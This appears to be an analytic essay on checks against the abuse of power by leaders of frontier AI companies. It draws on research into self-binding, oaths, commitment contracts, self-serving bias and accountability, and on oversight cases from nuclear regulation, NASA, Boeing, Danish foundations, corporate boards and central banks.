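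Overseers can rationalize too. Directors who like their fees can persuade themselves that the chief executive deserves the benefit of the doubt, and the head of a safety board may exaggerate dangers that make the board important. A Madisonian would reply that overseers can be biased as long as their biases oppose the leader's. In the words of *Federalist 51*, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Levinson and Vermeule both object that Madison never explained why officials would fight for their institution instead of their party or themselves. A director who hopes for a seat on another board may gain nothing by defending the powers of this one. Opposing biases help only if overseers have a personal stake in using their powers, and few company charters give them one.

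### Whom a founder's structure binds

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Elster (2000) abandoned his earlier view that self-binding was the essence of constitution-making. He was influenced by the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who remarked, "In politics, people never try to bind themselves, only to bind others." Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his old view. He pointed out that in the story of the Sirens, Ulysses had himself tied to the mast but also put wax in the rowers' ears.

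The wax protected the crew from the song, but it also left them unable to hear Ulysses or judge the danger for themselves. A board that leaders can't sway because it rarely hears from them may have a similar weakness.

Seip's remark fits some corporate structures well. The clause in Musk's 2017 terms that let any two directors stop OpenAI's board from growing would mainly have bound his co-founders. Vermeule reports a similar worry that politicians who create independent districting commissions will rig the commissions' powers, procedures and membership.

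A structure that a founder designs, such as a safety board, is an institutional check if abolishing it takes the consent of people the founder doesn't control. This is true even if the founder wrote its charter and chose its first members. A board that the founder can abolish alone is only a form of self-binding. Levinson quotes Thomas Hobbes on a sovereign who can repeal any law he dislikes: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound." An institutional check may also grow stronger over time, as the board's first members choose successors who owe the founder nothing.

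Spinoza, in a passage Elster quotes, describes kings who tell their judges to ignore any royal command that breaks established law. A judge who then refuses such a command is carrying out the king's earlier and more considered wish, but the judge must still decide which wish that is. In *Ulysses Unbound*, an essay that shares its title with Elster's book, Pelc (2026) recalls asking graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The crew could at least follow the orders he had given beforehand, but directors rarely have such instructions. A chief executive who asks them to relax a safety rule may be rationalizing or may have learned something important. A founder who wants to be bound could list, before the temptation arrives, the requests that directors should refuse.

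### Whether the two remedies add up

Suppose a leader's personal rules stop half of all abuses, and a board would also stop half. If their failures are unrelated, a quarter of abuses get past both, so together they stop 75 percent. If they fail in exactly the same cases, together they stop only 50 percent, the same as the rules alone. If the correlation *r* between their failures is between 0 and 1, they stop 75 − 25*r* percent.

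Failures of a leader's self-binding and failures of board oversight are probably positively correlated. An argument that persuades a leader to make an exception, such as that a reckless rival is about to win, may well also persuade directors who rely on that leader for information about the rival. A leader who has excused breaking their own rules will also find it easier to excuse giving the board an incomplete briefing. Directors with different backgrounds and their own sources of information would lower the correlation, but they would also disagree more.

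Personal rules can also make a board stronger. In the worked chain, suppose the leader keeps a rule never to mislead the board, which raises information from 0.6 to 0.9, and a rule never to remove overseers for using their authority, which raises durability from 0.3 to 0.9. The board then stops about 28 percent of abuses instead of 6. The rate drops back to 6 percent when the leader breaks both rules, so it averages about 17 percent if the leader keeps them only half of the time. The abuses that get through may include the worst ones.

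### Whether controls weaken conscience

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that adding a board does not change the leader's conscience. Frey and colleagues dispute this, arguing that a constitution designed for knaves tends to crowd out civic virtue, because people stop trying to deserve trust when the rules treat them as untrustworthy. In a company, an executive might come to think that anything the lawyers and the board allow is acceptable.

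Experiments give this some support. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) let one player set a minimum level of performance before a second player chose how much to do. Most of the second players did less when controlled, and most of those who reacted badly said they saw the control as a sign of distrust. The effect on the controlling player's payoff did not move steadily in one direction. Bohnet and Frey found that people performed contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. Weak enforcement increased trustworthiness and medium enforcement reduced it. A survey that Frey co-wrote found compelling evidence that outside incentives can strengthen inner motives as well as weaken them. None of these studies shows how a chief executive with billions of dollars at stake would react to a stricter board.

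*In defense of knavish constitutions* replies that politics creates knaves under any constitution, and that constitutions with guardrails cultivate virtue better than those without. The same could be true of running a frontier AI company, where success attracts people who want power and gives them reasons to keep it. Frey, in *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues*, also supports constraints. He wants rules that are strict enough to deter exploitation but still convey trust.

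The danger is greatest when a check weakens the leader's conscience but stops too few abuses to make up for it. Suppose conscience alone stops half of all abuses, and the company adds the board from the worked chain, which stops 6 percent of the rest. If having a board makes the leader slightly less scrupulous, so that conscience stops only 45 percent, the two together stop about 48 percent, and the company would have been better off without the board. If the board instead stopped half of all abuses, the company would do no worse than before even if the leader's conscience stopped none.

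## Experiments on restraint, power and accountability

Researchers have studied small-scale versions of the problem of restraining leaders, using students, online workers, bank customers and auditors. Nobody has measured how often a chief executive's conscience prevents an abuse of power, or how often a board does. Some of the field's best-known results failed to replicate, and several appear to rest on fabricated data.

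### Reminders and signatures

Mazar, Amir and Ariely (2008), in *The Dishonesty of Honest People*, argued that most people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If so, reminding people of their moral standards just before a temptation should reduce cheating. They paid students to solve number puzzles and let some of them report their own scores. Beforehand, some students tried to recall the Ten Commandments, and others recalled ten books they had read in high school. According to the *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, among students who could cheat, those in the commandments group claimed to have solved 1.45 fewer puzzles than those in the books group.

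That report describes 25 new attempts at the experiment, with 5,786 participants in total. In the main analysis of 19 attempts, Bruno Verschuere and colleagues (2018) found that people who recalled the commandments claimed 0.11 *more* matrices. The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which excludes anything close to the original effect. The theory about self-image could still be right, since recalling a list may do little to change how people see themselves. But a leader has no good reason to expect a reminder alone to have much effect.

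A second famous finding came from Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman, who reported in 2012 that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a declaration of accuracy at the top instead of the bottom. They had run two laboratory experiments, with 101 and 60 students, and a trial with 13,488 customers of a car insurer. Governments around the world put time and effort into applying the idea.

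The five authors later joined two colleagues who had been unable to reproduce the effect, and together they reported six studies with 5,794 people in *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020). In the original first laboratory experiment, signing first had lowered people's claimed performance by 1.05 standard deviations, a very large effect. When the team repeated that experiment with 1,235 people, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had odometer readings about 15,000 miles apart before the trial began, which suggested that the assignment had not been random.

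The journal retracted the 2012 paper in September 2021, according to Many Co-Authors' *Living #100*. Joe Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn, who write the blog Data Colada, had concluded that someone fabricated the insurance data, and their *Clusterfake* also presented evidence against the first laboratory experiment. Harvard investigated Gino's work, found direct evidence of data tampering and dismissed her, according to their *Data Falsificada #5* (2026). She has denied falsifying data. Ariely, the only author in direct contact with the insurer, has also denied fabricating any. He has said that a confidential investigation at Duke University cleared him of knowingly falsifying data, according to Poets&Quants' *Data Colada accuses Duke's Dan Ariely of tampering with data* (2026).

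The episode also bears on oversight. The original authors wrote in 2020 that they had always trusted the laboratory data. They began to question the results only after larger studies failed, and outsiders with access to the files found the signs of fabrication.

### Oaths

The retraction left open whether taking an oath helps at all, since the 2012 paper had mainly compared two places to sign. Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger test in *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, with 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Participants earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid 35 percent of it as a "tax" to the Red Cross, so they could keep more by underreporting. The researchers assigned each person to one of 21 oaths or to no oath. Ariely and Mazar are among the co-authors, but Zickfeld ran the study and analyzed the data.

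People who took an oath reported 86.2 percent of their income on average, compared with 82.3 percent for those who took none, a difference of only 0.09 standard deviations. Ten of the oaths had a statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The most effective one committed people to "provide honest information when reporting my final income from the sorting task", and it reduced the share who cheated from 31 to 19 percent. Oaths about the person's honor or character, or about earning the trust of fellow citizens, had little effect.

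This pattern fits Schelling's advice to make rules specific. A promise to show the board every failed safety test before a release may therefore work better than a promise to act with integrity. The evidence is only suggestive, because no wording did significantly better than a plain promise of honesty once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Their expert colleagues were also poor at predicting which oaths would work, with a correlation of only 0.07 between predicted and actual effects.

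People reported slightly more of their income when they took the oath immediately before reporting it (87.4 percent) than when they took it before the sorting task (85.0 percent). Both groups faced the temptation to underreport in the same online session as the oath, whereas a founder's pledge has to work years later.

Smaller studies also suggest that oaths reduce dishonesty, with exceptions. Zickfeld and colleagues discuss an earlier meta-analysis of 124 effects, which put the average benefit of oaths, pledges and honor codes at 0.27 standard deviations, or as little as 0.14 after correction for unpublished failures. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a benefit of 0.13 across several studies, though in one of them the oath made people less honest. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, a signed oath reduced the share of dishonest messages that future managers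 sent to another player from 56 to 41 percent. That overall drop could be due to chance, but the oath reduced lies that hurt the other player much more than lies that benefited both. Field trials on taxes, exams and insurance have had mixed or null results.

### Commitment contracts

People in these experiments faced no penalty for breaking an oath. Two trials in the Philippines tested precommitment instead. For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin worked with a bank to create an account that locked customers' savings until a date or an amount the customers had chosen. The bank offered the account to 710 people picked at random from 1,777 current and former customers, and 202 (28 percent) opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account, including those who declined it, than in the control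 group.

Xavier Giné, Karlan and Jonathan Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers a stricter contract. Smokers who signed it deposited their own money for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine and forfeited the money to charity if they failed. Only 11 percent signed up. Smokers who were offered the contract were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at 12 months. If the contract helped only those who signed it, it raised their chance of passing by about 3/0.11, or 27 percentage points.

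Both devices seem to have helped the people who accepted them, but most people refused. To accept, people have to recognize that they will be tempted later. Leaders who trust their future judgment have little reason to sign, so voluntary contracts may not bind the people who need them most. The co-founders' negotiation with Musk would be an example, if Altman's account of the contract Musk refused is accurate.

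The best-known experiments on precommitment are now in doubt. In 2002, Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported that people did better work with evenly spaced deadlines than when they chose their own or had a single deadline at the end. In one experiment, 60 people proofread three documents. Those with evenly spaced deadlines corrected 136 errors on average, and those with a single deadline corrected 71. Kyle Hyndman and Alberto Bisin could not replicate this result. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2026) examines a file that Hyndman received from Ariely's email account in 2006. In that file, 18 of the 20 people with a single deadline had a "twin" who had corrected exactly the same number of errors in each document. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* covers a related classroom study, in which 13 of 49 students' final grades departed from the formula used for everyone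 else. Twelve of the 13 changes favored the study's hypothesis.

The bloggers concluded that someone had tampered with both sets of data. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, asked the journal to retract the paper. Ariely acknowledged "serious anomalies" and said he could not explain them from his records or memory. Hyndman and Bisin did confirm one of the original findings, that some people want to bind themselves. The two Philippine trials do not depend on the 2002 data, but they concerned saving and smoking, which are very different from corporate control.

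### Power over other people's pay

In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested whether people keep to their own standards once they have power. Some weeks before the main experiment, business students in Switzerland completed a personality questionnaire that included a measure of honesty. In the laboratory, the students said which of three payments a "responsible leader" should choose. The leader could take 100 points and give a follower 70, split the points evenly at 90 each, or take 150 and leave the follower 10. Each point was worth two cents. Compared with the first option, the last gave the leader 50 more points and the follower 60 fewer, so the pair earned less overall.

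About 81 percent chose the first option, 16 percent the even split and 3 percent the selfish one. The researchers told everyone these results and then made 168 of the students leaders. Followers had no say. Each leader made 15 decisions, in three stages of five. For 96 leaders, the choices stayed the same throughout. The other 72 gained power twice, first by getting more followers and then by getting a new, even more selfish option.

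| Stage | Followers | Most selfish option | Leader's gain over the first option | Followers' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Leader 150, follower 10 | 50 | 60 |
| 2 | 3 | Leader 150, each follower 50 | 50 | 60 |
| 3 | 3 | Leader 250, each follower 10 | 150 | 180 |

Nearly all the leaders had said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the selfish option. Among the leaders who said this, 47 percent of those whose power stayed the same never chose selfishly in the last two stages, compared with 19 percent of those whose power grew. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20 to 39 percent as power grew, and stayed at around 14 percent for those whose power stayed the same.

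Students who had scored as honest made fewer selfish choices at the start. But gaining power seemed to increase selfish choices by a similar amount whether or not the leader had scored as honest. A company that picks an honest chief executive might therefore see less selfish behavior at first, but the same increase as the executive gains power. However, only 72 leaders gained power, so the experiment could have missed a moderate protective effect. An earlier study that Bendahan and colleagues cite did find that power led to more self-interested behavior among people who saw morality as less central to their identity. The result in the paper's title, that power corrupted people with high testosterone more, also needs repeating in a larger sample.

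Part of the change in the third stage may reflect a bigger prize, since the most selfish option now gained the leader 150 points instead of 50. A separate experiment helps distinguish the two explanations. Its 162 leaders each made one decision, without first hearing what others thought a leader should do. With one follower and three options, the estimated chance of a selfish choice was 39 percent. It rose to 61 percent with three followers, to 59 percent with a fourth, more selfish option, and to 78 percent with both. Adding followers made leaders more likely to choose selfishly even though it did not increase what they could gain.

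One possible reason, according to Bendahan and colleagues, is that leaders with three followers felt they were doing less harm because each follower lost 20 points instead of 60, although the total was the same. AI companies with hundreds of millions of users can likewise do a large amount of harm in total while each person loses very little.

The students had said what a responsible leader should do but had not promised to do it. Even among the leaders who gained no power, more than half broke their own standard. AI executives who say publicly that no one person should control AGI have also stated a standard without promising to follow it. The experiment gives little reason to rely on such statements once the speaker has that power.

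### Judging on behalf of a side

Selfish leaders in the Swiss game could see that they were making the group poorer. Self-serving rationalization is harder to study, because researchers have to show that people believe their own biased conclusions. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a series of experiments that showed this using a lawsuit.

Pairs of students read the same evidence from a Texas case in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and they tried to negotiate a settlement. If they failed, both paid legal costs and a real judge's decision determined the award. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned a bonus if the guess was close. Plaintiffs' guesses were about $14,500 higher than defendants'.

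The students' roles apparently affected how they read the evidence. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading it, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of pairs who learned them afterwards. The first group's guesses about the judge were also much further apart.

Telling students about the bias did not bring their guesses closer together, and they tended to expect it in their opponent. This supports Yudkowsky's doubt that people can correct for a bias just by knowing about it. Asking students to list the weaknesses in their own case did help, reducing the failure rate from 35 percent to 4 percent in one experiment. That result suggests an easy exercise for executives. Before arguing for more control, they could write down the best case against it and give it to the board.

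Babcock and Loewenstein also describe a study in which they and a colleague asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania which other districts were comparable to their own for salary negotiations. The districts the union presidents listed had average salaries about $700 higher than those the board presidents listed. Strikes were more common where the two sides' lists differed more. This is weaker evidence about cause because the researchers did not assign anyone to a side, but the participants were experienced negotiators in disputes that mattered to them.

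Overseers have the same problem. In *Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias*, Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman (2010) had participants play the buyer or seller of a company, or an auditor working for one of them. The auditors first publicly reported a value for the company, then gave a private estimate and earned money for matching the judgment of impartial experts. Their private estimates still favored the side they worked for, which suggests that they believed their biased reports.

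Experienced auditors showed a similar bias. In a 2002 article, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described giving 139 professional auditors a set of ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company had hired them, and half imagined working for an outside investor. The first group was on average about 30 percent more likely to conclude that the accounts followed the rules. Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive, or safety evaluators who hope for another contract, have a stronger reason to lean the same way than auditors with an imaginary client. Disclosing the conflict would not remove the bias, because they sincerely believe the opinions they give.

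### Answering to someone else

Checks on leaders depend partly on the idea that people decide more carefully when they have to explain themselves. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on this question in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and concluded that having to answer to others can reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on how the accountability is set up.

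Accountability works best when people learn that they will be held accountable before they form an opinion. They then tend to look for flaws in their own reasoning, if they do not know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, care about accuracy, be more interested in how people reached the decision than in a particular result, and have a legitimate reason to ask for an explanation.

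People who know their audience's opinion often just move toward it. If they have already committed themselves, they tend to spend their effort defending what they did. A chief executive who presents a finished release decision to the board has already committed. The board may hear a better argument than it would have a month earlier, but the decision will be no better.

Accountability can also make some biases worse, even when people try harder. Lerner and Tetlock describe experiments in which people held accountable gave more weight to irrelevant details or chose the option that was easiest to justify. An executive who answers to a board might likewise prefer a decision that looks good in the minutes.

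Later work has complicated the advice to judge people by their process. In *Accountability and Adaptive Performance under Uncertainty*, Welton Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability in a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their method, and the gap grew over time, but the second group was better at sharing useful knowledge.

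The forecasters could learn from their mistakes because they kept finding out whether they had been right. A safety board could do the same for frequent events, for example by comparing executives' predictions of how often a model will misbehave with how often it does after release. It cannot wait to see whether a decision causes a catastrophe, so it has to judge decisions with that risk by how they are made.

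### From students to chief executives

The leaders in the Swiss experiments did not seek their positions. This helps isolate the effect of power, but people who run AI companies have competed for years to get and keep control. Bendahan and colleagues note that people already inclined to abuse power may be more likely to seek it. If so, the experiments understate the problem. But investors and colleagues may filter out some of the worst candidates, which would have the opposite effect.

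The main Swiss experiment also involved far less money. Participants earned between $35 and $98, while Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Larger sums would not necessarily make people behave worse, because chief executives also have more to lose. The student leaders were anonymous and faced no punishment, whereas an executive has to consider reporters, prosecutors and employees who might resign. Isabel Thielmann, one of Zickfeld's co-authors, was similarly cautious about applying a tax game to real tax evasion, according to the Max Planck Society's *Oath against tax evasion*.

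A more basic difference is that the games have a known right answer. Someone who underreports their income knows the true figure, and a student who takes 150 points knows that the group loses. A leader who wants to keep control of an AI company may sincerely believe that everyone will benefit, and nobody can look up whether that is true. The lawsuit and auditing experiments are closer to this situation because they used ambiguous evidence and paid people to be accurate, so their results are more relevant to AI executives than those of the cheating experiments, even though they gave nobody much power.

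These experiments also do not cover the years over which a leader can replace directors, redefine a promise or become used to getting their way. AI companies could fill some of this gap with their own experiments. For example, a company could randomly assign its safety board to review each model release either before or after executives take a position. Outside experts who did not know which set of decisions was which could then compare how well each dealt with the evidence against release.

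## How separate safety authority and independent control have worked in other fields

Governments and companies have run checks for decades, long enough for leaders to capture them or cut their budgets. Nobody assigned these checks at random, so their record can't show exactly how much each achieved. But public inquiries, company accounts and inflation statistics often show which of the five conditions was missing when a check failed.

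### Nuclear power

From 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had to both encourage nuclear power and regulate its safety, so tightening a safety rule made it harder for commissioners to promote the industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *History* describes the AEC trying to protect the public without rules so strict that they would hold back a new industry. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later took over safety regulation from the AEC.

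President Gerald Ford signed a law splitting the Atomic Energy Commission on 11 October 1974 (Wellock and Boyle, 2025, *Atomic Fission*). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began regulating civilian safety the following January, while a different agency, now part of the Department of Energy, took over weapons and the promotion of nuclear power. The law also required directors and responsible officers of nuclear firms to tell the NRC about any defect that could create a substantial hazard. Those who knowingly failed to do so faced a civil penalty (Environmental Law Reporter, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974*). On paper, the NRC therefore had independence, authority and a source of information.

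The NRC (2014) credits the split with making oversight of the industry credible, but the agency is assessing itself. In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission chaired by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, which had inherited the AEC's regulatory staff.

A safety warning also failed to reach the operators who needed it, despite the duty to report defects. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the firm that designed both this reactor and the one at Three Mile Island warned colleagues that the same mistake could uncover a core. Nobody passed the warning on to the Three Mile Island operators, who made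 that mistake 18 months later.

No American power reactor has had a meltdown since 1979. Separating the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion may be part of the reason, but after 1979 plant owners also improved their training and set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has lasted despite challenges. Wellock and Boyle describe how it survived attempts to dismantle it in the early 1980s. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, who said he was given no cause.

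The leaders of a frontier AI company have the same conflict the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had, because they sell the models and also decide whether they are safe enough to release. The nuclear case suggests giving the safety decision to people whose success does not depend on sales. It also suggests that those people's attitudes will take longer to change than their jobs. Congress could split the AEC because it was a government agency, but dividing a private company's powers usually requires the consent of its owners or a regulator with legal authority over it.

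### NASA

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and punctured the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's management as much as the foam.

The managers of the space shuttle program controlled its schedule, budget and safety requirements, and could also waive those requirements. They had granted 3,233 waivers for components whose failure would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. More than 36 percent of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

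NASA's headquarters wanted to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and sent managers a screen saver that counted down to that date. Senior managers told the investigation board that there was no undue pressure to meet it, but their staff disagreed, and the board found that the evidence supported the staff. When foam struck another shuttle in October 2002, managers classified the incident as less serious than similar earlier ones and approved the next flight. While *Columbia* was in orbit, the head of its mission management team admitted in an email that the rationale for that approval had been "lousy".

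Each NASA program paid for its own safety staff. One safety official acted for the shuttle program, its space center and headquarters at the same time, and had to independently assess his own activities. During *Columbia*'s flight, managers turned down engineers' request for pictures of the wing that might have shown the shuttle was in danger. The engineers then had to prove the danger without them. The safety staff at the meetings were largely silent. They lacked independence from the program and had little information of their own.

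The board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's reactor program, which had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. In the Navy program, the engineers responsible for technical requirements did not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and the director served for at least eight years. The board recommended a similar technical authority for the shuttle, funded by headquarters and with the sole power to grant waivers. Board member Stephen Turcotte said the shuttle program should not decide its own margins, according to the aviation journalist Graham Warwick.

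NASA first gave this authority to selected engineers called technical warrant holders. A central pool paid for their work, they did not report to program managers, and they had equal standing with those managers on questions of human safety. In 2006, when this system was only a couple of years old, a new administrator moved the authority into the engineering departments of NASA's centers. Those engineers still had a separate chain of command, and NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes the later system as carrying out the board's recommendation.

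In 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft temporarily lost full control of its movement while carrying two astronauts to the space station. NASA admitted in February 2026 that its goal of having two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions. Its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that light supervision of Boeing had left the agency without the knowledge to certify the spacecraft confidently, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Michigan Public (2026) reported his view that more than 30 launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". NASA eventually brought Starliner home empty, and the astronauts returned safely on another spacecraft. The agency had kept its authority to refuse a risky flight but used it late and with too little information.

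An overseer can also lose its experts while keeping its legal powers. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports a safety panel's warning that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. An AI company that wants a lasting safety authority would need to protect the authority's budget and staff as well as its charter.

### Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new airliners, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this role, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

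Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered new software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. After an 18-month investigation, Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with a new Airbus model, and that the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight was "grossly insufficient".

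Boeing decided the pay and promotion of the delegated employees who checked its designs for the FAA. These employees understood the aircraft, but their concerns did not always reach the FAA. One of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, according to a finding by the committee that Business Jet Traveler reported. In a survey Boeing ran that year, 39 percent of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

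The FAA also lacked the motive to use its authority. After the first crash, it estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and after China, the European Union and Canada had done so.

In December 2020 Congress gave the FAA more control over who could act as a delegate and prohibited companies from interfering with delegates' work. The law did not fix Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not put four bolts back. The FAA then limited production to 38 MAX aircraft a month until October 2025. The limit gave Boeing a strong reason to improve, because the company lost sales for as long as it lasted.

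Boeing is probably the closest of these cases to frontier AI. In both, company staff know the most about the product and do much of the testing, and competition gives executives a reason to hurry. Safety teams at AI companies face the same conflict of interest, because their employer controls their pay and promotion, and they usually lack even a formal duty to a regulator. Harm from an AI model may also be harder to trace. Investigators of the MAX crashes could use flight recorder data to link both crashes to the same software, but harm from a model may be spread across millions of conversations or look like the user's fault.

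Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX had complied with the regulations. If so, it would have passed an honest check against them. AI companies mostly write their own safety standards, so an outside body that only verifies compliance could also approve an unsafe system.

### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations that have no owners control some large companies in northern Europe. The Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark holds about 28 percent of the shares in the drug company Novo Nordisk, but about 77 percent of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer Carlsberg in much the same way. Under Danish law, founders can't take back what they gave to a foundation, and the foundation needs a public authority's consent to change its basic purpose.

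Steen Thomsen, an economist at Copenhagen Business School, has studied these companies since the 1990s. His studies have generally found them about as profitable as other companies, even though nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company succeeds. In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish companies with foundation owners borrowed less, survived longer and replaced their managers less often.

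Longer survival suggests that this kind of control is durable. The low turnover of managers is harder to interpret. Foundations may choose good managers and give them time, or they may be slow to dismiss bad ones. Founders may also tend to give already stable companies to foundations.

Henry Hansmann and Steen Thomsen compared 113 foundation-owned Danish companies in *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013). Companies did better when the foundation's board was more separate from the company's management. One explanation is that foundation directors who do not also run the company find it easier to judge those who do.

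Foundations do sometimes use their power. In October 2025 Novo Nordisk's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave, after the foundation demanded bigger changes to the board than they wanted. The company had been losing ground to its American rival Eli Lilly. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, also became the company's chair. The foundation had the authority and a motive to act, but the outcome reduced the separation between foundation and company that Hansmann and Thomsen recommend.

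The Carlsberg Foundation's board is more independent in one respect, because the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects its members. But in 2007, when Carlsberg wanted money for a large acquisition, the foundation changed the rule that it must own most of the company's shares. It kept control through a majority of the votes, but had less of its own money at stake.

OpenAI's structure resembles that of Denmark's foundation-owned companies, since a foundation appoints the company's directors. The Danish record suggests that a company can compete for decades under such an owner. It doesn't show that such an owner would stop a profitable but dangerous product, because Thomsen's studies measured profits, debt and survival. Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg also have outside regulators for drug and food safety, so their foundations have never been the main protection for the public.

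### Independent directors

Most large companies rely on directors who don't work for them, and researchers have spent decades looking for evidence that this helps. In *The Non-Correlation Between Board Independence and Long-Term Firm Performance*, Sanjai Bhagat and Bernard Black (2002) studied 934 large American companies. Companies that did badly tended to add independent directors but did no better afterward.

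Independent directors may still affect whether a chief executive can be removed. Michael Weisbach found in *Outside Directors and CEO Turnover* (1988) that chief executives were more likely to lose their jobs over poor results when outsiders dominated the board. This effect seems to depend on who chose the outsiders. Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen found in *Co-opted Boards* (2014) that the link between poor results and dismissal was weaker when a larger share of the board had joined after the chief executive took office, even if those directors met the formal tests of independence.

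After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, new American rules forced some companies to add outside directors. In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (2010), Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas found that, among these companies, performance improved at those outsiders could easily learn about and worsened at those where information was hard to get. This fits Adams and Ferreira's model, in which a chief executive shares less information with a more independent board. Frontier AI companies are secretive and their technology is hard to understand, so adding outside directors without giving them expert staff might do little good.

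All these researchers measured results for shareholders, so they would count a board as a failure if it lowered profits by stopping a dangerous release.

### Central banks

Central bank independence is the best-known case of leaders limiting their own power. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in 1977 why a government might want to do this. Surprise inflation can briefly raise employment, so a government that has promised stable prices is tempted to break its promise once people believe it.

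In a simple version of the model, the government gains 4 units for each percentage point by which inflation exceeds what people expect, and loses *π*²/2 units when inflation is *π* percent. If people expect no inflation, the government's best choice is 4 percent, where it gains 16 units and loses 8. But people can work this out, so they expect 4 percent. The government still chooses 4 percent, but now it gains nothing and loses 8 units. If it could bind itself to zero inflation, it would lose nothing. One solution is to give control of interest rates to a central bank that cares less about short-term employment.

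Early evidence linked central bank independence to lower inflation. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988 in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993). Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and between 7 and 9 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no clear relationship with independence.

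Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti (1992) studied central banks in up to 72 countries. Legal independence was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones, where the law was a poor guide to practice. In developing countries, how often the head of the central bank changed was a better predictor of inflation.

Critics doubt that central-bank independence causes low inflation. Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that countries with a strong financial sector opposed to inflation get both an independent bank and stable prices. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron (1997) found that independence explained little of the difference in inflation between countries once they accounted for factors such as openness to trade and past inflation. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that delegation only moves the problem,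 because a government tempted to inflate can also take back control.

Turkey's central bank was independent by law, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan dismissed three governors between July 2019 and March 2021, the last one two days after the bank sharply raised interest rates. Annual inflation passed 85 percent in October 2022. Rising energy prices contributed, but the bank had been cutting rates while inflation rose.

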